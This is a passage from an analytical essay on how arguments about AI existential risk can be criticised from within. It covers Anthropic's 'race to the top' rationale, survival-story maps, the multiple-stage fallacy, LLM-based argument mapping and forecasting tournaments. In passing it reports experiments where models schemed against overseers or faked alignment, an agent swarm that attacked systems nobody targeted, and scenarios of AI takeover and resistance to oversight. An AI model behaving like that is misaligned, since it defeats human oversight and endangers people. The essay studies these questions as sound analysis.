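None of this shows that controllable AI is worse than uncontrollable AI. Suppose the risk of losing control is 20 percent and the risk of catastrophic misuse, if control holds, is 5 percent. The total risk is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 24 percent. If better control cuts the first risk to 1 percent, the total falls as long as the risk of misuse stays below about 23 percent. *Symbiosis not alignment as the goal for liberal democracies* suggests that democracies might aim for AI that is deliberately unaligned but lives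 in symbiosis with people, so that nobody can use it to concentrate power. The arithmetic supports that suggestion only with strong extra premises.

The critique's best-known targets also already accept its conclusion. Earlier in 2023, Pope had warned that AI would favour large, rich organizations because it is much easier to control than people are, and had asked for laws to limit this. Someone can consistently be optimistic about controlling AI and pessimistic about governments. The critique has force only against people who conclude that AI will be safe because it will obey us, without asking which people it will obey.

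Most pessimists attacked the premise instead. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quoted OpenAI's 2023 admission that it had no way to steer a superintelligence. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* argued that theories about an AI's behaviour are only really tested when the AI sees a way to subvert humanity, and that nobody can retrain it after a failure. Pope replied that the writer had completely misunderstood the point about white boxes. In the comments on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, Belrose denied that the argument works only for AIs resembling language models. Another commenter asked why Belrose and Pope were so sure that each generation of AI could help to align the next, and thought that this step alone carried more than a 1 percent risk. This objection returns the dispute to *H* and *D*.

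### Is either side harder to state consistently?

Critics have found similar gaps in pessimists' arguments. Salib's argument depends on whether an AI sees the danger of improving itself before it learns how. Whether preventing extinction has astronomical value depends on how soon the "time of perils", the current period of high extinction risk, ends. Pessimists who discount AIs' good behaviour need to say when AIs become able to fake it. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists what happens before the first superhuman AI among the questions their case leaves open.

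Both sides rely on often unstated claims about thresholds and timing, but more confident conclusions require stronger claims. Automated alignment works only if AI becomes useful before it becomes dangerous, the period in between lasts long enough, companies use that time for alignment work, and people can check the results. The chance that all four conditions hold can't exceed the chance of the least likely one. If this is the only route to safety, an optimist who puts the risk at 1 percent has to be at least 99 percent sure of each condition, while someone who puts it at 30 percent can have real doubts about all of them.

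By the rule about uncertainties, doubts of about 24 percent about each of the four conditions could justify a pessimist in giving the plan at most a 5 percent chance, but only if the four failures almost never coincide. They probably would coincide. A wide window, for instance, gives companies more time to check results and less reason to panic. If the conditions tend to hold or fail together, near-certain failure requires strong doubt about at least one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares strongly doubt that the window exists at all. The recent experiments count somewhat against them on easily measured problems and provide little evidence about the rest.

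Carlsmith mainly added the premise that a window exists or that people can make one, and he denied that an AI must have perfect goals to be useful. Supporters of the race can add that a decisive AI may still obey, or that a leader will slow down in time. Pope already accepted much of the conclusion about concentrated power, while Belrose denied holding the premise that future AI must resemble a language model. Carlsmith says he used to judge the difficulty of alignment by asking whether people could solve it alone, but now thinks that was the wrong question. He does not credit a critic of optimism with the change. It made him more hopeful, and nobody in these exchanges reported becoming more worried.

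## Does it count against a view that its holders do not act on it?

The critiques so far compare one belief with another, but people complain more often that someone doesn't live by a belief. A climate scientist who flies to a conference about carbon emissions is easy to accuse of this. She may fly because she doesn't believe her own warnings. She may believe them but be weak-willed, or care more about her career than about the tiny amount of warming her seat will cause. Or she may think the plane will leave with or without her, and that only a rule for everyone would help.

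These explanations reflect very differently on the scientist, but none of them affects how much carbon dioxide warms the planet. If her behaviour suggests that she doesn't believe what she says, people who relied on her word lose a reason to believe it, but people who have studied the measurements still have the same evidence.

"Flying warms the planet" and "I am flying" are consistent. To show that a person's beliefs conflict, a critic has to add a premise about how someone who holds the belief ought to act. The person or company being criticized can often dispute that premise, as AI companies do.

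### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic is trying to be the first to build self-improving AI, although the company itself warns that people could lose control of such AI or that it could leave too much power in a few hands. They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors while weakening its safety pledges, and conclude that it is "not a safe AI company".

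The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories include Soares, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone; Pinker, who calls most such scenarios preposterous; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. All three could sign because the statement attributes the warning to Anthropic without saying whether it is true. For the same reason, readers cannot learn from the statement how dangerous self-improving AI is.

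Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, lists the Center's more specific charges: that Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, that in February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. These charges concern honesty and reliability, and they would matter even if the risk were small.

### Why Anthropic builds what it warns about

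Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's account twelve days later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how developers behave and that the right choices can make it very small, so he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is to show that careful practices are possible and get rivals to copy them. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them.

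Amodei denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, describes a simpler motive. Coxon writes that people there understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build AI themselves. In a text quoted by forum user kouteiheika, Anthropic also argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier. Anthropic calls this "a calculated bet" rather than cognitive dissonance.

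### Would others build it anyway?

The bet relies on three premises:

1. Someone will build superintelligence soon, whether or not we take part.
2. The outcome will be safer with a careful company near the front, because that company may get there first or because others will copy its precautions.
3. Taking part does not add more danger than it removes.

An example with invented numbers shows how the premises combine. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30 percent if a rival builds superintelligence first and 20 percent if the careful company does. If the careful company takes part, it has a 25 percent chance of being first, and its example lowers its rivals' risk to 28 percent. The total risk is then 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 28, or 26 percent, compared with 30 percent if it stays out. Taking part is therefore safer as long as the extra competition adds less than 4 percentage points.

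Taking part reduces the risk very little if alignment is so hard that care makes little difference. If the risk is 96 percent with any rival and 95 percent with the careful company, taking part lowers it by only a quarter of a percentage point. A commenter on *Anthropic announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3* made this objection, and Samin, in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, asks what anyone gains if Anthropic builds the AI that kills everyone slightly earlier than OpenAI would have. So taking part makes most sense to people who think the danger is serious but manageable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says much the same about the company, and adds that Anthropic can be the best company available and still not be good enough.

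The argument also depends on how likely the first premise is to be true. If there were a 20 percent chance that nobody would build superintelligence without the careful company, perhaps because its refusal would help bring about a ban, staying out would carry a risk of 0.8 × 30, or 24 percent. That is less than the 26 percent risk of taking part, so the company should stay out. With these numbers, it should take part only if it is at least 87 percent sure that others would go ahead.

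Samin denies that others would build superintelligence anyway, and suggests that the companies could not carry on if everyone knew what readers of LessWrong know. The premise can also be true only because several companies believe it. Each is right that the others will build superintelligence anyway, but they might all stop if they could trust one another. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) blames competition for making every leading company spend too little on safety. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to be careful.

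People disagree about how much danger Anthropic has added. The forum post *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate* claims that founding a competitor sped up AI more than any of the company's safety work could offset, though its author admits to skipping many nuances. Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in late 2025, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and says Anthropic itself might cause the disaster. He also thinks the company probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like. His beliefs are consistent with his job only because they include premises such as this one.

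Carlsmith doesn't think the benefits of superintelligence currently justify the risk, so the only possible excuse he sees for building it is that someone else might do so otherwise. Amodei calls a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, partly because AI could advance medicine and reduce poverty. Showing that rivals would stop too would therefore remove the excuse Carlsmith sees, but only part of Amodei's case.

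### What conduct would count against the argument?

If a company builds dangerous AI only because others would build it anyway, it should want that situation to change. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (2026) isn't sure whether being safer than your competitors justifies building superintelligence. But he thinks anyone who builds it for that reason must also do everything possible to change the situation.

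Outsiders can check this. If a company opposed limits that would bind every company, or refused a verifiable offer to stop together, that would count heavily against the argument. Anthropic's record is mixed. Amodei has called for laws that limit AI self-improvement and slow the most advanced development, and he wants American states to be able to pass stricter ones. But Mowshowitz describes an earlier draft bill, leaked from the company, that would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill.

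A company should also go no faster than the argument requires. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading, so Anthropic has to show that the extra influence of being in front justifies the extra danger. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project proposes a more demanding plan, in which developers would pause research now while governments sought an international deal. They would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Developers would thus test the claim that others will build AI anyway before relying on it.

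A company has difficulty judging that claim fairly. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, written three months after leaving Anthropic, points out that the company's case for going fast depends on distrusting its rivals. The more charitably its staff see OpenAI, the harder it is for them to justify their own work. Zarkesh thinks this gives them an incentive to view competitors pessimistically, and sees good faith in OpenAI's recent decision to publish closely guarded figures on how well its models predict text.

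Some critics try to infer a company's real plan from its actions. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the forum user CA23 (2026) infers that Anthropic intends to race to the most capable AI it can control, use its lead to work on alignment, and then gamble on using a superintelligence to end the danger. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month. But a company racing for profit, or one with no plan, might have behaved the same way so far.

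### Will a developer stop?

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause by itself under certain conditions. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thought the company was shedding a "veneer of safety", according to *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. A kinder reading is that a careful company that stops alone may make the world more dangerous if less careful rivals carry on, so the argument for taking part is also an argument against promising to stop. But Anthropic already had those rivals when it made the promise. Anyone deciding how far to trust its present promises should take that into account, even if the change was sincere.

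Amodei now says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Outsiders can't observe what a company believes, so this is harder to check than a promise to stop when a model fails a particular test.

Anthropic has since delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. No incident forced the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones.

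So competition doesn't rule out every delay, and a critic who treats the broken pledge as evidence of insincerity has to count the delay as some evidence the other way. But Anthropic itself decides when the delay ends. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. A delay of weeks doesn't show whether a company would stop long enough to lose its place, which is the case that matters most to people who doubt it would.

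A sincere company that feels unable to stop may behave much like an insincere one, so lawmakers don't have to settle what Amodei believes before deciding whether to rely on voluntary pledges.

### Why don't pessimists do something drastic?

Sceptics make a similar complaint about pessimists. They say pessimists can't really believe that AI companies are about to kill everyone, because if they did, they would be sabotaging data centres instead of writing essays.

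This argument assumes that a large enough danger justifies anything. Most people don't accept that in other cases. Someone can think that abortion is murder, or that factory farming is an atrocity, and still think it wrong to bomb a clinic or shoot a farmer. A pessimist who rejects violence as wrong is therefore acting on all their beliefs, including the moral ones.

Violence would also be very unlikely to work. Destroying one data centre would delay one company for a while, but its rivals would continue. An attack would also turn the public and governments against the people warning about AI, most of whom want an international agreement that needs public support. Yudkowsky's 2023 essay in *Time* did call for force, but by governments enforcing a treaty, if necessary with air strikes on data centres that broke it.

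Pessimists who say that attacking people would not stop AI development, because rivals would continue, rely on the same premise as the companies. They depend on it less, because such attacks would be wrong even if they helped. Stopping work on superintelligence harms nobody in that way, so a company that keeps building it has to rely much more heavily on the claim that stopping would do no good.

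A milder complaint is that pessimists save for retirement and don't bet against the stock market. But someone who puts the risk at 20 percent has, by their own estimate, an 80 percent chance of needing a pension, and a bet that pays out after everyone is dead is worthless. The complaint is fairer against someone who claims to be almost certain that everyone will die within a few years, since that person has little reason to save.

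Many pessimists have changed their lives because of their beliefs. Coxon and Benton left Anthropic, and the leaders of several groups that campaign full-time for a pause signed the November statement. This is good evidence that they are sincere, but they could still be wrong. Sceptics who treat calm behaviour as evidence that pessimists don't believe their warnings would also have to treat drastic behaviour as evidence that they do, and neither would be much evidence about AI.

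### Who changed their mind?

Amodei replied mainly by adding a premise, that Anthropic's participation makes AI safer. He also denied that the company's strategy is to rush to be first. Pessimists deny that drastic action follows from their beliefs.

Several people did change their views, mostly about Anthropic. Zarkesh left Anthropic partly after losing confidence that the company's existence made the world better off. A blogger used to complain that Amodei was building superintelligence despite putting the risk of extinction at around 25 percent. In *A mistake too critical of Anthropic specifically*, the blogger now advises people who insist on making AI more capable to do it at Anthropic, because of its better safety culture.

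Amodei has also changed his mind about slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he says the idea made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He attributes the change to AI's growing ability to speed up its own development, and to an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on computer systems that nobody had asked them to target. He does not credit anyone who accused him of inconsistency.

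## Do argument maps help to find inconsistencies?

Much of the dispute between Barnett and MIRI's researchers was about which premise MIRI had held. An argument map, a diagram or structured list showing which claims support or oppose others, makes critics write a premise down before they attack it. It also shows when several conclusions depend on the same premise.

Take an optimist who wants to win the race to superintelligence and expects AI to solve alignment. A small map of those views might look like this:

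- **Claim A: We should build more capable AI as fast as we can.**
  - Supported by *P*: a rival is a few months behind, and we must not let it overtake us.
- **Claim B: Once AI reaches human level, we will use it for alignment before we build anything stronger.**
  - Supported by *Q*: human-level AI will be able to do alignment research.
  - Opposed by *P*, if the rival is still close behind at that point.
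    - Possible answer: by then the danger will be so obvious that everyone will slow down.

*P* appears twice in the map, once for each claim. In a long essay, the two passages might be far apart. The map also separates the optimist's premise from the critic's added premise that the rival will still be close behind, and it has a place for the premise that would remove the conflict.

But the conflict appears on the map only because someone drew the line from *P* to B. An optimist who had never noticed the conflict could leave that line out, and the map would look consistent. A map is therefore better for checking a suspected conflict than for discovering one.

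Practice with argument maps seems to improve reasoning. In a 2018 study at Princeton, Simon Cullen and three colleagues followed students in a 12-week seminar who mapped arguments from philosophy papers. These students improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than a comparison group on logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. Graders who did not know who had taken the seminar also scored the seminar students' essays 0.87 standard deviations higher. However, the researchers did not assign students at random, so the seminar may have attracted keener ones. The researchers also measured how well individuals analyse arguments, not whether people who disagree come to agree.

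In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published a diagram of the main disputed hypotheses in AI alignment, hoping to help researchers identify where they disagreed. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project expanded this into a much larger map. The project's first report ran to 147 pages even though the map was still incomplete, and few critics will check their arguments against a map that large.

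### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), use a map small enough to remember. It starts from an argument with two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If they do, they will destroy humanity.

The three philosophers use "destroy" to mean extinction, near-extinction, or people losing the ability to make meaningful choices, at any time in the next few thousand years. If humanity survives, at least one premise is false. They describe two ways each premise could fail and raise a challenge to each.

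| Survival story | Why humanity survives | Main challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science is too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI. | AI is improving fast and may soon improve itself. Millions of human-level AIs might be dangerous enough. |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research. | Countries do not agree that AI is so dangerous, and each has reasons to carry on. |
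| Alignment | Powerful AIs have goals that give them no reason to destroy us. | AIs and people will compete for resources and for control. |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous AIs. | Every safeguard can fail, and small risks add up. |

The long time span makes oversight especially difficult. A 1 percent risk of disaster per century leaves a 74 percent chance of surviving thirty centuries. AI could help make AI safer, but Cappelen and colleagues expect periods when new abilities get ahead of the safeguards.

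Optimists often dismiss stories about AI catastrophe as speculative. Cappelen and colleagues point out that anyone who expects humanity to survive also relies on some story, which may be just as speculative. Once an optimist says which story they rely on, a critic knows which premises to examine.

The map also shows a conflict between two popular ways of reducing risk: banning AI research and preventing accidents. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research. By 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. So someone who hopes for a ban but works on preventing accidents may be making the ban less likely. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that people who want a ban should prepare to use any accident or near miss to argue for one, though they don't recommend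 causing accidents.

Alignment and oversight conflict in a similar way. The alignment story suggests treating AIs as partners, perhaps with rights, while oversight means monitoring them and disabling the ones that misbehave, which could give them a reason to resist. Neither conflict is a contradiction, since someone can pursue both approaches and accept that each makes the other a little harder. But people who work on only one approach could easily miss these conflicts.

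### What the critics disputed

Svarc's *Defending Alignment*, one of several replies to the paper in *Philosophy of AI*, disputes only the challenges to the alignment story. Svarc argues that countries have conflicting goals and seek power, but that this alone gives little reason to expect them to destroy humanity. Similarly, a father needs some power and money to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always want more. Instrumental convergence is the claim that AIs will find power useful. According to Svarc, the challenge needs the much stronger claim that AIs would do best to seek power even if this destroyed us, which Cappelen and colleagues never defended. Svarc also objects to a list of alignment failures that they cite as evidence against training on human feedback, because half the examples are older than that method.

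Cappelen and colleagues reply to critics that countries deter each other because they are roughly equal in strength, which people and a superintelligence might not be. They also cite newer experiments in which leading models schemed against their overseers or pretended to be aligned. But they say that they never called alignment extremely unlikely, and that their argument needs only a substantial chance of failure. The two sides are therefore closer than they first appear. They still disagree about whether the challenges rule out great confidence in alignment, which Cappelen and colleagues think they do and Svarc denies.

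Dung doubts that the list of stories is complete. Perhaps there will be many superhuman AIs that nobody controls, and they will stop one another from taking over. People could then survive even though AI had become powerful, its goals were bad, and no human was overseeing it. Adding a fifth story called "anything else" would complete the list, but nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of. Leaving out a way to survive makes the risk look too high, so Dung regards the resulting estimate as an upper bound. The usual argument, which lists the steps to a catastrophe, leaves out other routes to catastrophe and so gives a lower bound.

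Cappelen and colleagues accept the fifth story and agree in principle that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons to stay away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. You might miss a reason, but probably not an important one. The comparison is a little generous to their method, because people have experience of guests missing parties but none of a civilization surviving superintelligence.

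Vredenburgh, drawing on work by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, argues that people might not be safe even if AI stopped improving. Weaker AI could spread through the economy, government and the armed forces until they all depended on it and on each other. A shock that would once have been harmless could then bring them down together, as happens in financial crises. There might also be no warning. Banks ran down their cash reserves for decades, but because they could borrow from each other, there were no failures to prompt stricter rules. If AI risk builds up in the same way, the accident that persuades people to ban AI could come too late. Vredenburgh would also call it an existential catastrophe if people survived but lived miserable lives.

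Cappelen and colleagues reply that if weaker AIs gradually destroyed humanity, they must have been powerful enough to do it, so this would not be a technical plateau as the paper defines it. This reply keeps the list complete but changes what readers have to estimate. Someone who gives a 50 percent chance that AI will never become superintelligent should give a lower chance that it will never be able to destroy humanity, even gradually.

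The map made this exchange more orderly than most disputes in earlier sections. Each critic could say which part was wrong, and the authors accepted a new story without giving up the rest. But nobody reported a new estimate of the risk.

### How the layout drives the number

Cappelen and colleagues also use the map to estimate the probability that AI destroys humanity, which would require all four stories to fail. They multiply the probability that the first story fails by the probability that the second fails if the first has, and so on. In this table, each story's figure is the probability that it succeeds if the ones before it have failed.

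| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

They consider the strong optimist's confidence unreasonable and conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5 percent or so. Suppose you think there is an 80 percent chance that one of the two plateaus will save us. To keep the total risk below 5 percent, you need to be more than 75 percent sure that alignment or oversight would work if neither plateau did.

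The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, but their probabilities of survival, 34 and 99.99 percent, differ only by a factor of about three. The disagreement can therefore seem enormous or moderate, depending on whether you compare the probabilities of destruction or survival.

The risk estimate also depends on how many survival stories are on the list. If the moderate optimist adds Dung's fifth story and gives it 50 percent as well, the risk falls from 6 to 3 percent. That would be right if the optimist had missed a real way to survive, but wrong if they had already counted it as a kind of oversight.

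Listing the steps to a catastrophe has a similar effect. If each of five steps has a 90 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of catastrophe is 59 percent. Someone who wants a different number can lower it by splitting the steps further and giving each part a modest-looking 90 percent, or raise it by listing separate routes to catastrophe instead. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the second trick as the same error in reverse. Ten independent routes with a 5 percent chance each give a total risk of 40 percent.

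### The dispute over five stages

Bentham's Bulldog, the blogger who criticized Thorstad's mathematics, used a list of this kind in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It gives five reasons why a misaligned AI might not destroy or disempower humanity, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones have failed:

1. Nobody ever builds a superintelligent agent (10 percent).
2. Ordinary training is enough to align it (70 percent).
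3. Better alignment methods work (70 percent).
4. A near miss frightens people into shutting dangerous AI down (60 percent).
5. The AI is unable to defeat humanity (20 percent).

The chance that all five stages fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6 percent. To reach a 95 percent chance of catastrophe with five such stages, a pessimist has to be about 99 percent sure that each will fail. Bentham's Bulldog uses this layout against people who think catastrophe is nearly certain, and Cappelen and colleagues use it, just as legitimately, against people who think the risk is negligible.

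Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that Bentham's Bulldog had committed what Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy. Yudkowsky's example was forecaster Nate Silver's estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the 2016 Republican nomination. *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) explains that Silver listed six stages, gave Trump a 50 percent chance of passing each, and arrived at about 2 percent. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that, by the same reasoning, Trump should still have had only a 25 percent chance after passing four stages. Prediction markets gave him 74 percent at that point. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than Silver had assumed, and so more likely to pass the next two.

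In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky identified three mistakes people make when they estimate an outcome's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. They do not adjust their estimates enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they tend to give every stage a middling probability, so a long enough list makes anything look unlikely. He advised against reasoning this way at all. That goes too far, because multiplying conditional probabilities is correct mathematics, and the mistakes are in choosing the stages and the numbers.

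The first mistake can make a large difference. Suppose there is a one in four chance that alignment is hard. Ordinary training and better methods each have a 90 percent chance of failing if it is hard and a 10 percent chance if it is easy, so each has a 30 percent chance of failing overall. But if ordinary training fails, alignment is probably hard, and the chance that better methods also fail rises to 70 percent. Using 70 percent instead of 30 percent in the third stage raises the risk from 2.6 to 6 percent.

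Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and claimed to have already allowed for earlier failures in the figures. Harms answered that saying so isn't enough, and objected to taking an "outside view" of each step, or roughly guessing its probability from general experience. Guessing this way can also produce alarming numbers. If you guess that humanity has a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, you get a 63 percent chance that superintelligence kills everyone within the century.

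Harms also thought the list left out other kinds of disaster, such as people deliberately misusing an obedient AI or gradually losing power to AIs. Bentham's Bulldog had estimated the risk of misuse at about 8 percent, but separately from the five stages. So a reader who remembers only the 2.6 percent will underestimate how worried Bentham's Bulldog is about AI.

The estimate could be wrong in the ways these objections describe, but they don't show that it is. Much depends on whether researchers would have a 70 percent chance of aligning a superintelligence after ordinary training had failed to align it. The list helped to single out that question, which people can now discuss directly.

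Two people can agree on an argument map and still mean different things by the words in it. Harms restated the five stages and asked Bentham's Bulldog to confirm that the restatement was accurate, but a reader still noticed a possible misunderstanding. In the second stage, Bentham's Bulldog had written "RLHF", one method of training on human feedback, and Harms had argued at length that this method would not be enough. The reader thought Bentham's Bulldog had meant ordinary alignment methods in general. Harms agreed that, if so, much of his section on that stage might fail.

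Combining the two layouts, as Dung proposes, can reveal inconsistencies in one person's beliefs. Suppose someone gives each of the four survival stories a 50 percent chance, which implies a risk of at most about 6 percent. The same person then gives each step of a five-step argument for catastrophe a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier steps hold. That implies a risk of about 17 percent, or more if there are other routes to catastrophe. These estimates can't both be right, and a critic can show this using only the person's own numbers.

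### Mapping a debate with language models

Drawing maps by hand takes a long time. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to map what guests said about AI in long interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. A version from September 2026 covers almost every episode up to March of that year.

Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, first summarized what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI, then listed the guest's conclusions and the premises for each. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared their work and made the final decision. The models sorted premises into facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and value judgements. They then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones on the same topic to find premises that could not both be true, and marked which disagreements were *roots*, meaning they did not depend on any other disagreement.

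One comparison is between Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the dangers are manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. The models found seven disagreements, four of which depended on a fifth, about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The other two, which also didn't depend on any others, were about whether good AIs could stop rogue ones, and whether people could invent countermeasures as they usually do when a disaster allows no second chance.

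The models found a specific disagreement in 7,477 pairs of arguments about existential risk, and most of these disagreements stemmed from differences over causes and forecasts.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 29% | 40% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% |
| Facts | 39% | 19% |
| Value judgements | 17% | 11% |

So the two sides mostly share a view of the present and disagree about how AI will develop. If so, a critic who wants to argue from an opponent's premises should find plenty of shared facts to start from, but will usually also need a causal premise that the opponent is quite likely to reject.

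Koçak and colleagues asked two doctoral students to check 200 of the extracted arguments, and both students accepted 196 without reservation. But the students worked from summaries written by the models, and they did not check the later step, in which the models compared arguments and classified disagreements. The researchers had also tailored their instructions to these particular models and this podcast, and say anyone using the method on another debate would have to do the same. Fridman's guests may not represent everyone who argues about AI.

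For internal critique, the unstated premises are a bigger problem. About three quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one, which the models supplied by assuming that the speaker meant to be coherent. A speaker could deny holding such a premise. Assuming coherence could also hide the inconsistencies that a critic is looking for, because the models may fill a gap that the speaker could not have filled.

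The method doesn't test whether an argument is sound, either. The investor Marc Andreessen told Fridman that pessimists contradict themselves by imagining an AI that can destroy the world but is foolish enough to follow a rule blindly. The models listed this claim as one of Andreessen's factual premises. Pessimists reply, as they did to Pinker, that the AI would understand but not care, so someone still has to judge whether the contradiction is real.

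Koçak and colleagues were studying disagreements between people, so they left out 72 pairs in which the same speaker made both the optimistic and the pessimistic argument. A critic looking for inconsistencies would want to read those pairs first, although some of the speakers may have changed their minds between interviews and others may have held two compatible views.

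## What happened when people who disagree about AI risk worked together?

Koçak and colleagues mapped the arguments of podcast guests, who were mostly talking to an interviewer and so rarely had to describe an opponent's view and hear whether they had got it right. They would have to do this in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree decide in advance how to examine their dispute, often with a neutral moderator, and then do the work and publish the results together.

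The psychologist Daniel Kahneman recommended adversarial collaboration to limit the effects of bias, according to the encyclopedia article *Adversarial collaboration*. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has also written about it. Clark (2022) argues that scientific disputes persist partly because scientists judge research by their prior beliefs and pick methods that favour the conclusions they want. If both sides agree on a test beforehand, neither can easily dismiss the result.

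Adversarial collaborations often produce modest results. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2026) examined an old dispute in political psychology about whether conservatives change their beliefs less readily than other people. The effects were very small and not very consistent. The joint paper advises against broad claims about ideology and suggests studying the particular situations in which ideology does make people rigid.

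The researchers who applied the method to AI risk asked people for forecasts, because nobody can run an experiment to see whether AI will destroy humanity.

### The 2022 tournament

Tetlock helped found the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people spent four months forecasting dangers to humanity. Some were experts on those dangers, and others were *superforecasters*, generalists with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars. The rules rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

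The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Despite the rewards, neither group persuaded the other much.

Some readers thought the tournament had not given persuasion a fair chance. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never heard the arguments about AI extinction before, and that some of the "AI experts" might just be people who make robot arms. Participants also had to divide their time among dozens of other questions.

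### Eight weeks on one question

The Institute responded with a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It had 22 participants. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The Institute expected each of them to put the chance above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, had recommended many of them.

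The sceptics began by reading Karnofsky's essays on why this may be the most important century in history, and later questioned specialists from organizations including Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

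The table shows their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so their estimates hardly changed as a group. In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised one, but the sceptics had little to do with this. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to pay attention to AI. Three of the six said they had become more hopeful about how governments and society would respond, and one gave no reason.

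Another had decided that AI was more likely to take over without killing everyone. The study counted only extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years, as an existential catastrophe, so this person could lower their estimate without becoming more optimistic. The sixth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. This is the only change that looks like a response to evidence about the dispute itself. The concerned group relied on a premise about such extinctions, since many of them compared our position with that of the large animals our ancestors wiped out.

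### Did they understand each other?

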